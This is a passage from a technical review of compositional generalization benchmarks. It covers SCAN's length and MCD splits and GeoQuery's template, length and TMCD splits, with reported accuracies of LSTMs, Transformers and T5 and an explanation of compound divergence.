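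A network trained on answers of at most 22 actions may produce its end symbol too soon. To measure how much early stopping contributed to the failure, Lake and Baroni made the decoder continue until its answer had the correct number of actions, taking its second choice whenever it tried to end sooner. The LSTM's accuracy rose only from 13.8 to 23.6 per cent, but the GRU's rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent.

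The experiment separates producing the right actions from stopping at the right point, which exact match scores together. Stopping too early accounted for about half of the GRU's errors but few of the LSTM's. Even when the output length was supplied, the GRU's accuracy fell from 95.8 per cent on commands requiring 24 actions to 22.8 per cent on those requiring 48.

Newman and colleagues suspected that learning to predict the end also damages a network's other predictions, because it leads the network to track its position in the answer. They therefore removed the end symbol from training and supplied the length only at test time. On the original split, an LSTM trained this way scored 61 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for one that had learned to predict the end and was also given the length at test time. The hidden states of the two networks suggest why. Unlike the network trained without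 an end symbol, the ordinary network got stuck in one state once the end symbol became the most probable choice, even though the researchers had blocked that symbol. It then repeated its last action or produced unrelated ones.

However, supplying the length gives away part of the answer. "Run around right twice" means RTURN RUN eight times, and "run around right thrice" means the same pair twelve times. A network that keeps repeating the pair will get both commands right if the evaluation stops it at the correct length. Newman and colleagues observed their network completing "thrice" commands by repeating the last few actions.

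In 1,512 test commands, the only phrase missing from training is the one carried out last, so a network given the output length could complete it by repetition. Together with the 776 commands made entirely of familiar phrases, these make up 58 per cent of the test. When given the length, Lake and Baroni's GRU scored 60 per cent, and the LSTM and Transformer that Newman and colleagues trained without an end symbol scored 61 and 58 per cent. A score of about 60 per cent is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to count to three. Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, though, since the GRU got some 48-action commands right, and these begin with a missing phrase that the network has to finish without help.

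### How a Transformer represents position

Transformers may stop early because of how they represent order. Attention alone does not distinguish the first word from the tenth, so most designs add a position encoding. An absolute encoding gives each place in the sequence its own code, and on SCAN's length split the network is never trained to produce a thirtieth action. A relative encoding represents the distance between two items, and most of the distances that matter in a long answer also occur in short ones.

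Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) argue in *The Devil is in the Detail* that absolute encoding is the main cause of the stopping problem in Transformers. They tested this on the original split and on versions with higher cutoffs, which Newman and colleagues had made so that the missing phrases would appear in training. The table gives median percentage accuracy over five runs. A Universal Transformer uses the same weights in every layer.

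| Network | Longest training answer: 22 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, decides when to stop (Newman and colleagues) | 16 | 8 | 61 | 60 | 85 |
| LSTM, no end symbol, length supplied (Newman and colleagues) | 61 | 57 | 83 | 90 | 100 |
| Transformer, absolute positions, decides when to stop (Newman and colleagues) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Transformer, relative positions, decides when to stop (Csordás and colleagues) | 20 | 12 | 61 | 100 | 100 |
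| Universal Transformer, relative positions, decides when to stop (Csordás and colleagues) | 20 | 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With a cutoff of 30 or 40, relative encoding takes the Transformer from almost complete failure to a perfect score, without any help with the length. The low scores at 22 and 24 appear to have a different cause. With a cutoff of 24, the missing phrases occur in only eight training commands, each time alone, and 12.5 per cent of the test commands don't contain them. With a cutoff of 22, that share is 19.8 per cent. A network that handled every familiar phrase at any length and failed on all the others would get the scores observed, 12 per cent at 24 and 20 per cent at 22. Csordás and colleagues likewise conclude that the remaining difficulty is one of systematicity, because the network must combine rules in ways that are absent from training. A low score on the original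 split can therefore reflect a problem with length, with systematicity, or with both.

Later studies differ on which encoding is best. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared five options on ten tasks, including SCAN's length split. They used decoder-only Transformers, in which each word can attend only to earlier ones, so the network can infer word order even without an encoding. Using no encoding ranked best overall, closely followed by the relative encoding from T5, a pretrained Google model. Absolute encoding did poorly. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) objects that the absolute encodings in that comparison were not trained at the higher positions. It finds absolute encoding more powerful than none when every position occurs in training, as is standard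 for large language models.

*Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025) has a Transformer learn its own relative positions and reports nearly perfect accuracy even on SCAN's longest answers. But the training answers made the task easier by first spelling out each "thrice" as three copies of its phrase. The reported figures also average the three best results from repeated tests during training, which somewhat inflates them.

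### What a learner with the right rules would do

Lake and Baroni consider the split fair. Anyone who knows how to "walk around", how to "jump" and what "and" does can "walk around and jump", even if they have never performed that many actions in a row. On this view, stopping is part of understanding the command. The rule for "thrice" says that the answer ends after the third repetition, so a learner that applies it does not need to know whether it has reached the 22nd action or the 40th. If a network stopped "jump around left thrice" after 22 actions, it would have made eleven turns and eleven jumps, which fits no reasonable reading of "thrice". (Lake and Baroni do allow that even people might fail on very long sequences.)

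Results from Shaw and colleagues support this reply. Their program extracts translation rules by searching for the smallest set that explains the training data. On SCAN it used only the 500 shortest training examples, and its rules were 100 per cent accurate on the length split. The short commands therefore contain enough information for a learner biased towards compact rules, and ordinary networks must fail because of how they learn.

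In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025) trained a small Transformer on random artificial grammars to carry out one step of a decomposition at a time. At test time, the system receives SCAN's rules and their order of priority, and it replaces each part it has solved with a placeholder before taking the next step. It scored 99.4 per cent on the length split. An ordinary Transformer trained on SCAN scored 13.6 per cent, and adding the rules to its input raised this only to 15.9 per cent. Having the rules was therefore not enough without a procedure for applying them in small steps. But small random errors in the rules reduced the system's accuracy on SCAN as a whole to below 0.1 per cent.

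### GeoQuery's length split

Shaw and colleagues split GeoQuery by query length, with the 440 shorter examples for training and the 440 longer ones for testing. T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters, scored 39.1 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent on the standard split. A version of T5 with 3 billion parameters did slightly worse, at 36.8 per cent. The consistent pattern in the errors was that T5's answers were hardly ever much longer than the longest query in training.

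This looks like the same stopping problem, now in a pretrained model and on questions written by people. T5 uses the relative encoding that did well in Kazemnejad and colleagues' comparison, so a good encoding does not prevent the problem. On SCAN's length split, T5-Base scored only 14.4 per cent. A small part of the difficulty on GeoQuery is unrelated to length, because 4.3 per cent of the test examples contain a FunQL symbol that never occurs in training.

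Knowing the right rules may make length harmless, but finding them all is much harder on GeoQuery than on SCAN. The rule-extracting program that was perfect on SCAN scored 37.4 per cent on GeoQuery's length split, slightly below T5-Base. Its rules covered too little of the varied wording in the questions, so it produced queries for only 43.3 per cent of them, though 86.4 per cent of those queries were correct.

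Fu and Liu (2026) report newer results on both datasets in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. They first trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on the correct answers. They then added reinforcement learning, in which the model generates eight answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. One scoring rule rewarded only exact matches, and another gave partial credit. Their GeoQuery split has 540 training and 280 test examples, so the scores are not comparable with those of Shaw and colleagues.

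| Model and training | SCAN length | GeoQuery length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary training | 11.9% | 43.2% |
| Llama, with reinforcement learning | 18.5–23.4% | 45.9–46.2% |
| Qwen, ordinary training | 18.4% | 28.2% |
| Qwen, with reinforcement learning | 21.8–22.7% | 32.1–33.8% |

Reinforcement learning helped, but it apparently did not teach the models to handle many more commands. When Fu and Liu gave the ordinarily trained Llama ten tries at each SCAN command, it produced at least one right answer for 23.8 per cent of the commands. After reinforcement learning, the figure was at most 24.4 per cent. The training mainly made the first attempt about as good as the best of ten. Accuracy still declined as the required answers grew longer.

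The best Llama version matched the correct pattern of actions at 92 per cent of positions, but only 23 per cent of its answers were entirely correct, a few points above the 19.8 per cent that the phrase-book learner would get. Both models date from 2024 and are small by 2026 standards, so these results do not show how the leading models would do on either split.

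## Query patterns never seen in training: GeoQuery's template split

GeoQuery's template split holds out whole query patterns of any length, whereas the length split holds out long queries. A model therefore cannot answer a test question in the template split by reusing a training query with a different name in it. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues proposed the template split in 2018 as the "query split", and showed how well a system could do on the ordinary split without composing anything.

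### Choosing a known query and filling in the name

The ordinary split is a question split, which divides the dataset one question at a time. "What states border Texas?" can be in the training set while "What states border Massachusetts?" is in the test set. In slightly simplified SQL, their queries are:

```
SELECT border FROM border_info WHERE state_name = 'texas'
SELECT border FROM border_info WHERE state_name = 'massachusetts'
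```

These become the same query template when a placeholder replaces the state's name. A system that has stored the template from the first question can answer the second by recognising which template it needs and filling in "massachusetts".

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built a baseline system that stores every template in the training set and can only choose one of them and fill its gaps with words from the question. An LSTM reads the question in both directions and labels each word as the filler for a particular gap (such as the first city) or as filling none. A small second network then uses the LSTM's final states to choose a template.

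This system got 57 per cent of GeoQuery's ordinary test, the question split, right, while the best neural network in the study got 71 per cent. If the system had always chosen the right template and filler, it would have scored 78 per cent, because the other 22 per cent of test questions need a template that is not in the training set. No system in the study reached 78 per cent, so their scores on this split are not evidence that any of them could compose a new query.

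### Holding out whole templates

To build the template split, the researchers replaced the names in every query with placeholders and grouped the examples whose queries had become identical. They then randomly assigned each whole group to the training set, the test set, or the development set, which is used to adjust a model before the final test. The two questions about borders therefore always end up in the same set.

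The template-filling baseline scores zero on this split by design. The table gives percentage accuracy on GeoQuery with SQL as the target. In the last two columns, placeholders also replace the names in the questions.

| System | Question split | Template split | Question split, names replaced | Template split, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template-filling baseline | 57 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
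| Sequence-to-sequence network | 27 | 7 | 49 | 14 |
| The same with attention | 63 | 21 | 73 | 31 |
| The same with attention and copying | 71 | 20 | not tested | not tested |
| Network that generates the query as a tree | 62 | 31 | 68 | 23 |
| Network trained with extra paraphrased questions | 66 | 40 | 71 | 49 |

Every network did much worse on the template split, but none scored zero, so they must have composed some new queries. Their errors show how strongly they relied on old ones. In a breakdown of the copying network's answers, 84 of the 126 wrong answers on the template split matched some other query in the dataset, apart from the names. (The breakdown has 56 of 182 answers right, or 31 per cent, which does not agree with the 20 per cent in the main results.)

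The network was also more likely to fall back on a known query when the correct one was short. The correct queries averaged 18 symbols when it made this mistake and 21.5 when it was right. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suggest that longer queries lead the network to recombine pieces, which the template split requires.

### What placeholders remove from the task

Replacing the names in the questions with placeholders makes the task easier. In "what states does the mississippi run through?", a system has to recognize that "mississippi" is a name, determine that it means the river and not the state, and put it in the right place in the query. If a placeholder already marks it as a river's name, the system only has to put it in the right place.

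Replacing names with placeholders raised the accuracy of the network with attention by ten percentage points on each split. The gap between the splits stayed at 42 points, so trouble with names does not explain why the template split is harder. The effect varied between systems, and the network that generates trees did worse on the template split with placeholders than without them.

Shaw and colleagues also use placeholders, but theirs are "m0", "m1" and so on, which do not distinguish a river from a state. They still mark which words form a name, and the model does not have to spell the name out. A score with placeholders is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would handle real questions from the public, and comparing it directly with a score without them can be misleading.

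### What counts as new depends on the query language

Shaw and colleagues made a new split of 441 training and 439 test examples for their FunQL experiments, instead of reusing the 2018 split, because templates that differ in SQL can be identical in FunQL. For example, "What is the population of Texas?" and "What is the population of Austin?" need different SQL templates, since one query uses the states table and the other uses the cities table. In FunQL, both become `answer(population_1(m0))` when "m0" replaces the place name. A split based on SQL could put one question in training and the other in the test set, where a model that produces FunQL would only have to repeat a query it saw in training.

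SQL also allows several queries for the same question. For a question about the most populous state bordering Pennsylvania, the reference query sorts the states by population and takes the first. The copying network's query instead found the highest population and then looked for the state that had it. Exact match counted this as an error, although the two queries mean the same thing and differ only in their templates.

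Two questions can also have the same SQL query but different logical forms in the older, Prolog-like version of the dataset, as with "What state has the largest capital?" and "Which state's capital city is the largest?" A split based on SQL has to keep them together, but one based on logical forms can put the first in training and the second in test. The second then counts as a new combination, although it asks for the same fact.

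When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues retrained an earlier system on logical forms, the template split made little difference to its scores. They suggest that logical forms are closer to the wording of the questions and so encourage a model to learn how the parts combine. Near-duplicates such as the two questions about capitals may also have made the test easier.

Herzig, Shaw and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the query language more directly in *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Pre-trained Models Using Intermediate Representations*. They kept the questions and the split the same and changed only the form of the query that the model produces first, called an intermediate representation, which a second step converts into the final query. They removed the parts of SQL that questions rarely mention, such as the list of tables and the conditions that link one table to another.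 One T5 model produced the shortened query and another restored the missing parts.

On the template split of ATIS, a dataset of questions about flights, the best version raised T5-Base's accuracy from 32.9 to 47.8 per cent. On GeoQuery, accuracy rose only from 79.7 to 83.5 per cent, a gain of about seven of the 182 test questions, and larger T5 models did worse with the rewritten queries than without them. The GeoQuery results alone are therefore weak evidence that rewriting the queries helps.

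The effect was much larger on SCAN, where Herzig and colleagues put brackets around repeated groups of actions. T5-Base's accuracy rose from 14.5 to 54.7 per cent on the length split and from 66.1 to 100 per cent on the turn-left split. The commands and actions stayed the same, but the brackets made the grouping explicit. A low score on a compositional split can therefore come partly from how the answers are written, so a claim that a model fails on "new combinations" needs to specify the language in which they are new.

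### How different a new template has to be

The split treats every template absent from training as equally new, however much it differs from the training templates. If the training set contains "What is the largest city in Texas?" but has no question about the smallest city in a state, then "What is the smallest city in Texas?" has a new template. A model that has learned "smallest" from other questions only has to swap one function for another. A question that nests one superlative inside another also has a new template if no training question does so.

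Creating extra training examples from existing ones gives some idea of how many of the new templates are easy to produce from the training data. In *Learning to Substitute Spans towards Improving Compositional Generalization*, Li, Wei and Lian (2023) do this by swapping phrases between training questions when the words at the phrases' edges occur in similar contexts, and making the matching swap in the queries. For instance, replacing "largest" with "largest city in the smallest" turns a question about the largest state into one about the largest city in the smallest state.

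With FunQL as the target, this raised an LSTM's score on the template split from 58.6 to 81.4 per cent. The score of BART, a pretrained model, rose from 71.9 to 89.5 per cent, close to the 90.6 per cent it reached on the question split with the same method. Many of the held-out templates must therefore be simple rearrangements of phrases from the training set. The method itself assumes that such phrases are interchangeable, so the higher scores are not evidence that the networks discovered this themselves.

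A stricter rule would also ignore differences in table and column names. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) replaces these names with general labels before grouping the queries, so queries with the same structure always end up on the same side of the split. This rule would be hard to apply to GeoQuery, because the most common pattern alone covers far more questions than the SQL version's test set holds. That pattern would have to go into training, or the test set would consist largely of one kind of query. The rule that ignores only specific names is still common, and *FRASE* (2025) applies a similar one to a dataset of 30,225 questions with queries in SPARQL, another database language.

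The template split also does not guarantee that every part of a test query occurs in training. If a function appears in only one template and that template goes into the test set, a model cannot learn the function's name. Shaw and colleagues found such unseen symbols in 0.9 per cent of test queries in GeoQuery's template split, compared with 1.4 per cent in their random split. The 0.9 per cent is about four examples, too few to have much effect on the results.

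On Spider, a larger text-to-SQL dataset covering many databases, 30.3 per cent of test examples contained symbols unseen in training, so the split is hardly compositional by the usual definition. T5-Base still got 53.9 per cent of those examples right, probably because the input listed all table and column names. It scored 61.6 per cent on the other examples and 59.3 per cent overall, so unseen symbols explain only a small part of the drop from its 82.0 per cent on a random split of Spider.

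### Why T5 loses so little

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, tested several models on the FunQL template split that Shaw and colleagues made. The table combines the two studies' results.

| Model | Standard split | Template split |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (Sun and colleagues) | 74.0% | 46.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining (Sun and colleagues) | 82.3% | 56.7% |
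| BART (Sun and colleagues) | 89.2% | 77.1% |
| T5 (Sun and colleagues) | 92.5% | 91.0% |
| T5-Base (Shaw and colleagues) | 92.9% | 87.0% |
| T5-3B (Shaw and colleagues) | 93.2% | 83.1% |
| Rule-extracting program (Shaw and colleagues) | 76.8% | 61.9% |

T5-Base lost only 5.9 points on the template split, and part of that loss may come from the smaller training set, which has 441 examples compared with 600 in the standard split. On the SQL version, where the two training sets are almost the same size, Herzig and colleagues found that accuracy dropped only from 80.6 to 79.7 per cent. In 2018, the copying network's accuracy had dropped from 71 to 20 per cent.

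Pretraining evidently helps, because the two networks trained from scratch each lost more than 25 points. But T5's result does not show that it can compose queries in general. The same T5-Base scored only 39.1 per cent on GeoQuery's length split and 54.3 per cent on the TMCD split, which is designed to separate the fragments in training from those in the test. The template split separates only complete templates, and the fragments inside a new template have usually appeared in training.

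Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022) provide evidence in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* that such fragments matter more than complete templates. They fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and BART on template splits and similar splits of five datasets, not including GeoQuery. On more than 93 per cent of examples, at least three of the four models either all succeeded or all failed, so difficulty depended mostly on the example and its relation to the training set.

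The researchers then looked for a rule to predict which examples were hard. Under their best rule, a test query is hard if it contains a small fragment that never occurs in training, such as one function applied directly to another, and the training set has no similar fragment. Two fragments are similar if they differ in one symbol and the symbols that differ tend to have the same neighbours. By this rule, "smallest city" should be easy for a model trained on "largest city", even in a new template.

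To test the rule, Bogin and colleagues built splits that held out a fragment and all similar ones. On COVR, a dataset of computer-generated questions, average accuracy fell from 94.6 per cent on template splits to 19.7 per cent on the new splits. When they left about half of the similar fragments in training, accuracy was 92.6 per cent. If GeoQuery works the same way, T5's high score means that it can assemble familiar fragments, or close relatives of them, into a new query. This is a form of composition that the template-filling baseline cannot do, but it is much less than full mastery of the query language.

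A low score on the template split is also hard to interpret because GeoQuery has so few examples. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024) reports that Transformers did better on this split than neurosymbolic models, which combine neural networks with explicit symbolic structure. The paper suggests that models with built-in compositional structure might do better with more data, since around 500 varied examples may be too few for them to identify the structure of the queries.

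Results also depend on which templates happen to be in the test set. In *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on three existing template splits of GeoQuery, which differ only in how the templates were randomly divided. With each test question, they gave the model four training examples chosen by a program they had trained for this. The model scored 59.6, 33.8 and 48.5 per cent on the three splits, compared with 78.2 per cent on the standard split. The scores still ranged from 46.7 to 64.1 per cent when a different selection program could see the correct query and look for examples that shared its symbols.

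The 26-point difference between splits of the same kind is larger than most of the differences between models in the table above, which were all tested on a single template split. Because they were tested on the same split, their ranking is more reliable than their exact scores, but another draw of templates could change both. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct dates from 2023, and nobody appears to have published template-split scores for the leading models of 2026.

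## Maximising the difference in combinations: the MCD and TMCD splits

GeoQuery's template split keeps whole queries apart, but most fragments of a held-out query still occur in training. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping the fragments apart as well. In earlier splits, people had chosen what to hold out by intuition, such as one verb in longer commands or all the long outputs. Keysers and colleagues instead measured how much the combinations in training differ from those in the test, and had a program search for a split that makes this difference as large as possible. They call the result a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split.

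### Atoms and compounds

An atom is a smallest building block of an example, and a compound is a combination of atoms. Keysers and colleagues set two principles for a test of composition:

1. Every atom in the test also occurs in training, and the atoms are about as frequent in one set as in the other.
2. The compounds in the test differ as much as possible from the compounds in training.

Without the rule about atoms, a model might fail only because a word common in the test was rare in training. In their example, the training set consists of "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set consists of "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The atoms occur equally often in both sets, and only their combinations are new.

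In SCAN, the atoms are the rules that generate commands and their actions. Keysers and colleagues' version of the grammar has 38 of them. For each command, their program records which rules it applied and which applications depended on which others. This record forms a graph, and the compounds are pieces of it. In "jump opposite left after walk twice", the rules for "walk", "twice" and "after" are three of the atoms. "Twice" applied to "walk" is a small compound. "After" with a "twice" phrase in second place is another, and it is the same compound whichever verb is repeated. A split that separates compounds can therefore hold out small phrases, abstract patterns and nearly complete commands at once.

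### Calculating the divergence

Let *p*ₖ be the share of compound *k* among all the compounds in training, and *q*ₖ its share in the test. Keysers and colleagues compare the two sets of shares with the Chernoff coefficient:

*C*_α = Σₖ *p*ₖ^α · *q*ₖ^(1−α)

The coefficient is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the two sets have nothing in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives the divergence. The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the exact training shares matter. It is 0.5 for atom divergence and 0.1 for compound divergence.

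Suppose there are only two compounds. The first makes up 90 per cent of training and 10 per cent of the test, and the second the reverse:

```
α = 0.1:  0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9
          = 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847      divergence 0.15

α = 0.5:  0.9^0.5 × 0.1^0.5 + 0.1^0.5 × 0.9^0.5
          = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6            divergence 0.40
```

The same mismatch counts for much less at α = 0.1. The reason is easier to see if each term of the sum is rewritten as *q* · (*p*/*q*)^α, the compound's share of the test multiplied by a factor that depends on how rare it is in training:

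| Frequency in training, relative to the test | Factor at α = 0.1 | Factor at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 |
| A tenth | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| A hundredth | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Absent | 0 | 0 |

At α = 0.1, a compound that is a hundred times rarer in training than in the test still counts as mostly familiar, but one that is absent from training counts as entirely unfamiliar. If the second compound in the example disappeared from training, the compound divergence would rise from 0.15 to 0.87. Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1 because, for a test of new combinations, it matters more whether a compound occurs in training at all than whether its frequencies match. They wanted atom frequencies to match, so they chose the stricter 0.5 for atoms.

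Compounds overlap, so a simple count would include some information twice. If "opposite left" appeared only inside "jump opposite left", the shorter compound would add no information. Keysers and colleagues therefore weight each compound by how independent it is. They find the larger compound that most often contains it, calculate the proportion of its occurrences that fall inside that larger compound, and subtract this from 1. A compound that appears inside the same larger one 60 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.4, and one that always does has a weight of 0. The number of possible compounds is very large, so they keep only those with the highest total weights.

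### Building an MCD split

The program that builds the splits starts with an empty training set and an empty test set and adds examples to each in turn. At every step it picks the example that brings the two divergences closest to their targets, which for an MCD split are the highest possible compound divergence and an atom divergence of at most 0.02. This greedy algorithm doesn't look ahead, so it may miss the best possible split. To reduce that risk, it sometimes removes examples it added earlier. It also makes some choices at random, beginning with the first example, so different runs separate different compounds. Keysers and colleagues made three MCD splits of SCAN, each with about 8,000 commands for training and 1,000 for testing. They used only half of the dataset, which they found gave a good balance between a high divergence and a large training set.

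They also rebuilt several older kinds of split at the same size and measured them. The pattern splits in the table, which are SCAN's counterpart to GeoQuery's template split, group commands whose inputs or outputs become identical when similar words or actions are treated as the same.

| SCAN split | Atom divergence | Compound divergence | Average training output, relative to test output |
|---|---|---|---|
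| Random | 0.000 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Output pattern | 0.003 | 0.221 | 108% |
| Input pattern | 0.005 | 0.240 | 99% |
| Input length | 0.106 | 0.380 | 50% |
| Output length | 0.034 | 0.437 | 37% |
| MCD (three splits) | 0.014–0.020 | 0.734–0.736 | 63–76% |

The last column shows that an MCD split is also, to some extent, a length split. Long commands contain more of the large, rare compounds, so many long commands end up in the test set even though the program isn't instructed to separate commands by length. Keysers and colleagues see this as a strength because one split covers several aspects of composition. The drawback is that a network that stops too early, as many did on SCAN's length split, will score lower here for the same reason.

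The jump split violates the atom principle. Keysers and colleagues calculated its atom divergence as 0.08, four times their limit. The divergence is this high because "jump" is far more common in the test set than in training. This quantifies Loula and colleagues' complaint that the split mainly tests how fast a network learns a new word.

### Scores on the MCD splits

Keysers and colleagues trained three networks on the SCAN splits and on splits of CFQ, a much larger set of computer-generated questions about films and the people who make them. The table gives average accuracy.

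| Network | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 99.9% | 6.1% | 97.4% | 14.9% |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 1.1% | 98.5% | 17.9% |
| Universal Transformer | 99.9% | 1.2% | 98.0% | 18.9% |

Pretraining helped only a little on SCAN. Shaw and colleagues list 15.4 per cent for T5-Base and 11.6 per cent for the larger T5-3B. These models all date from 2020 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published MCD scores for the leading models of 2026.

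Methods that do well on SCAN's older splits can still fail on MCD splits. Russin and colleagues' two-stream network scored 91.0 per cent on the jump split but 2.9 per cent on MCD. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that GECA, which creates extra training examples by exchanging fragments that occur in similar surroundings, reached 82 per cent on the jump and around-right splits but less than 52 per cent on MCD. Exchanging "jump" for "walk" fills the one gap in the jump split's training set, but an MCD split has many gaps of different kinds.

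Every network got this CFQ question wrong: "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?" (M0 and M1 stand for film titles). The training set had 1,432 questions with two joined verbs in this position and 909 with two joined objects, but none with both. The networks produced a query in which the director directed both films but edited only the first. Keysers and colleagues argue that a compositional learner should be able to combine the two patterns. On SCAN, Shaw and colleagues' rule-extracting program scored 100 per cent on the MCD splits, which is direct evidence that the training sets contain enough information to solve them.

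### How well divergence predicts accuracy

The same program can produce splits with compound divergences below the maximum, so Keysers and colleagues could test whether divergence predicts accuracy. They built at least three splits of CFQ at each divergence from zero upwards in steps of 0.1, and trained each network five times on every split. van Zee (2020), one of the researchers, writes in a Google blog post that 0.7 was the highest divergence they could reach. Average accuracy fell from over 95 per cent at zero divergence to under 20 per cent at 0.7.

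In a linear fit, compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy (an R² of 0.81 to 0.88), depending on the network. The difference in average length between training and test examples accounted for only 11 to 22 per cent. Keysers and colleagues conclude that divergence seems to capture the core difficulty these networks have with composition. On SCAN, accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent up to a divergence of about 0.2 and then fell in the same way.

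The comparison with length probably overstates the relative importance of divergence, because the researchers deliberately varied divergence over its whole range, while length mostly varied as a side effect. When they split CFQ by output length, the networks did worse than the split's divergence would predict, so length must add some difficulty of its own.

Splits with nearly the same divergence can also differ widely in difficulty. The three MCD splits of CFQ all have divergences between 0.69 and 0.72. The networks scored between 29 and 37 per cent on the first split but averaged 15 to 19 per cent over all three, so they must have averaged roughly 10 per cent on the other two. A model's score on a single MCD split is therefore hard to interpret without other models' scores on the same split.

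Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ*, repeated the experiment with up to about 900,000 training examples. Even with the largest training sets, a Transformer made about ten times as many errors at a divergence of 0.2 as at zero. But at higher divergences, its error rate was still falling after the rate on random splits had levelled off. More data therefore does reduce the difficulty, if slowly. (Tsarkov and colleagues kept the size of the network and the amount of training fixed, which may have limited the gains.)

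### GeoQuery's TMCD split

An MCD split requires a record of the rules used to generate each example. GeoQuery has no such record because people wrote its questions. Shaw and colleagues therefore defined atoms and compounds on the target query alone, and called the result a target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) split.

The atoms are the individual symbols of FunQL, and the compounds are combinations of a function with the symbols directly inside it. For example, the query for "which state has the highest peak in the country" is:

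```
answer(intersection(state, loc_1(highest(place))))
```

It has six atoms. Its compounds include `loc_1(highest)` and `highest(place)`, but not `loc_1` with `place`, which are two levels apart.

Shaw and colleagues' algorithm starts with a random split into two halves of 440 examples each. It first swaps examples between the halves until every atom occurs at least once in training. It then swaps pairs of examples that increase the compound divergence without breaking this rule, and stops when it finds no more.

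TMCD splits have a much looser rule about atoms than MCD splits. Keysers and colleagues require atoms to have similar frequencies in training and test, while Shaw and colleagues require only that each atom appear in at least one training example. An atom can therefore appear once in training and many times in the test set.

| GeoQuery split | Test examples with an unseen atom | Compound divergence | T5-Base accuracy |
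|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3% | 0.03 | 92.9% |
| Random | 1.4% | 0.03 | 91.1% |
| Template | 0.9% | 0.07 | 87.0% |
| Length | 4.3% | 0.17 | 39.1% |
| TMCD | 0% | 0.19 | 54.3% |

The template split's divergence is barely higher than a random split's, which fits T5's small loss of accuracy on it. But a higher divergence does not always mean a harder split. The length split is clearly harder than the TMCD split, though its divergence is slightly lower. The mismatch is greater on the text-to-SQL dataset Spider, where the TMCD split has a divergence of 0.18 and the template and length splits have 0.08. T5-Base still did best on the TMCD split, with 60.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.3 on the template split and 49.0 on the length split. Unseen atoms may explain part of this, because they occur in more than a quarter of the test examples in Spider's template and length splits but in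 none of those in its TMCD split.

GeoQuery's divergence of 0.19 is not directly comparable to SCAN's 0.73. SCAN's compounds include large pieces of a command, which are rare and therefore easy to keep on one side of the split. GeoQuery's compounds consist only of neighbouring symbols, and some of these combinations occur in so many queries that both sides inevitably contain them. The SCAN algorithm could also leave out half of the commands, while the GeoQuery algorithm had to place every example. A divergence of 0.19 may therefore be close to the maximum possible for GeoQuery under this definition.

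The formula limits how much of each test can be new. If a share *s* of the compounds in the test are absent from training, they add nothing to the coefficient, and the rest can add at most (1 − *s*)^0.9. With a divergence of 0.19, *s* can be no more than about 21 per cent. With SCAN's 0.73, it can be as high as 77 per cent. Even 21 per cent could make a test hard, because one new compound is enough to make a query unfamiliar. If each query had five compounds, nearly every test query could in principle contain a new one.

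### What T5 gets wrong on the TMCD split

Shaw and colleagues analysed the 201 of 440 test questions that T5-Base answered incorrectly. In 52 of them (26 per cent), T5 made its first error where the correct symbol would have completed a three-symbol sequence that never occurs in training. For example, the correct query for "how many states are next to major rivers" contains "major" followed by a comma and "river", which never occurs in training. T5 instead wrote "major" followed by a comma and "intersection", which occurs there 28 times. It also added a placeholder for a name, although the question contains no name.

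A test of composition should find errors like these, because the model had seen both symbols in training but produced a familiar sequence where the question required a new one. Shaw and colleagues suggest that the decoder had adapted too closely to the typical order of symbols in the training queries. T5's answer to the question about the highest peak fits this explanation. It began with "answer" and "highest", and 83 per cent of occurrences of "highest" in training come directly after "answer".

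The overall score is harder to interpret because, in 53 per cent of the wrong answers, the correct query contains an atom that occurs in only one training example. (This group of errors overlaps with the previous one.) Shaw and colleagues take this as a sign that T5 has trouble learning a symbol from a single example. If so, many of the errors have the same cause as those on the jump split, where the networks had too little training on one of the parts. The TMCD split's looser rule about atoms allows this, and the matched atom frequencies of an MCD split would largely prevent it.

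The 53 per cent is only suggestive, however, because Shaw and colleagues do not report how many correct answers also involve such an atom. If the share were about the same among correct answers, rare atoms would not explain the errors. The 26 per cent is better evidence, since it concerns the exact place where each answer went wrong.

As on GeoQuery's length split, the varied wording of the questions adds to the difficulty. The rule-extracting program produced a query for only 43.7 per cent of the questions, though 94.1 per cent of those queries were correct. A compound divergence calculated from the queries alone does not measure new wording, which can also lower a model's score on this split.

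### Objections to divergence as a measure of difficulty

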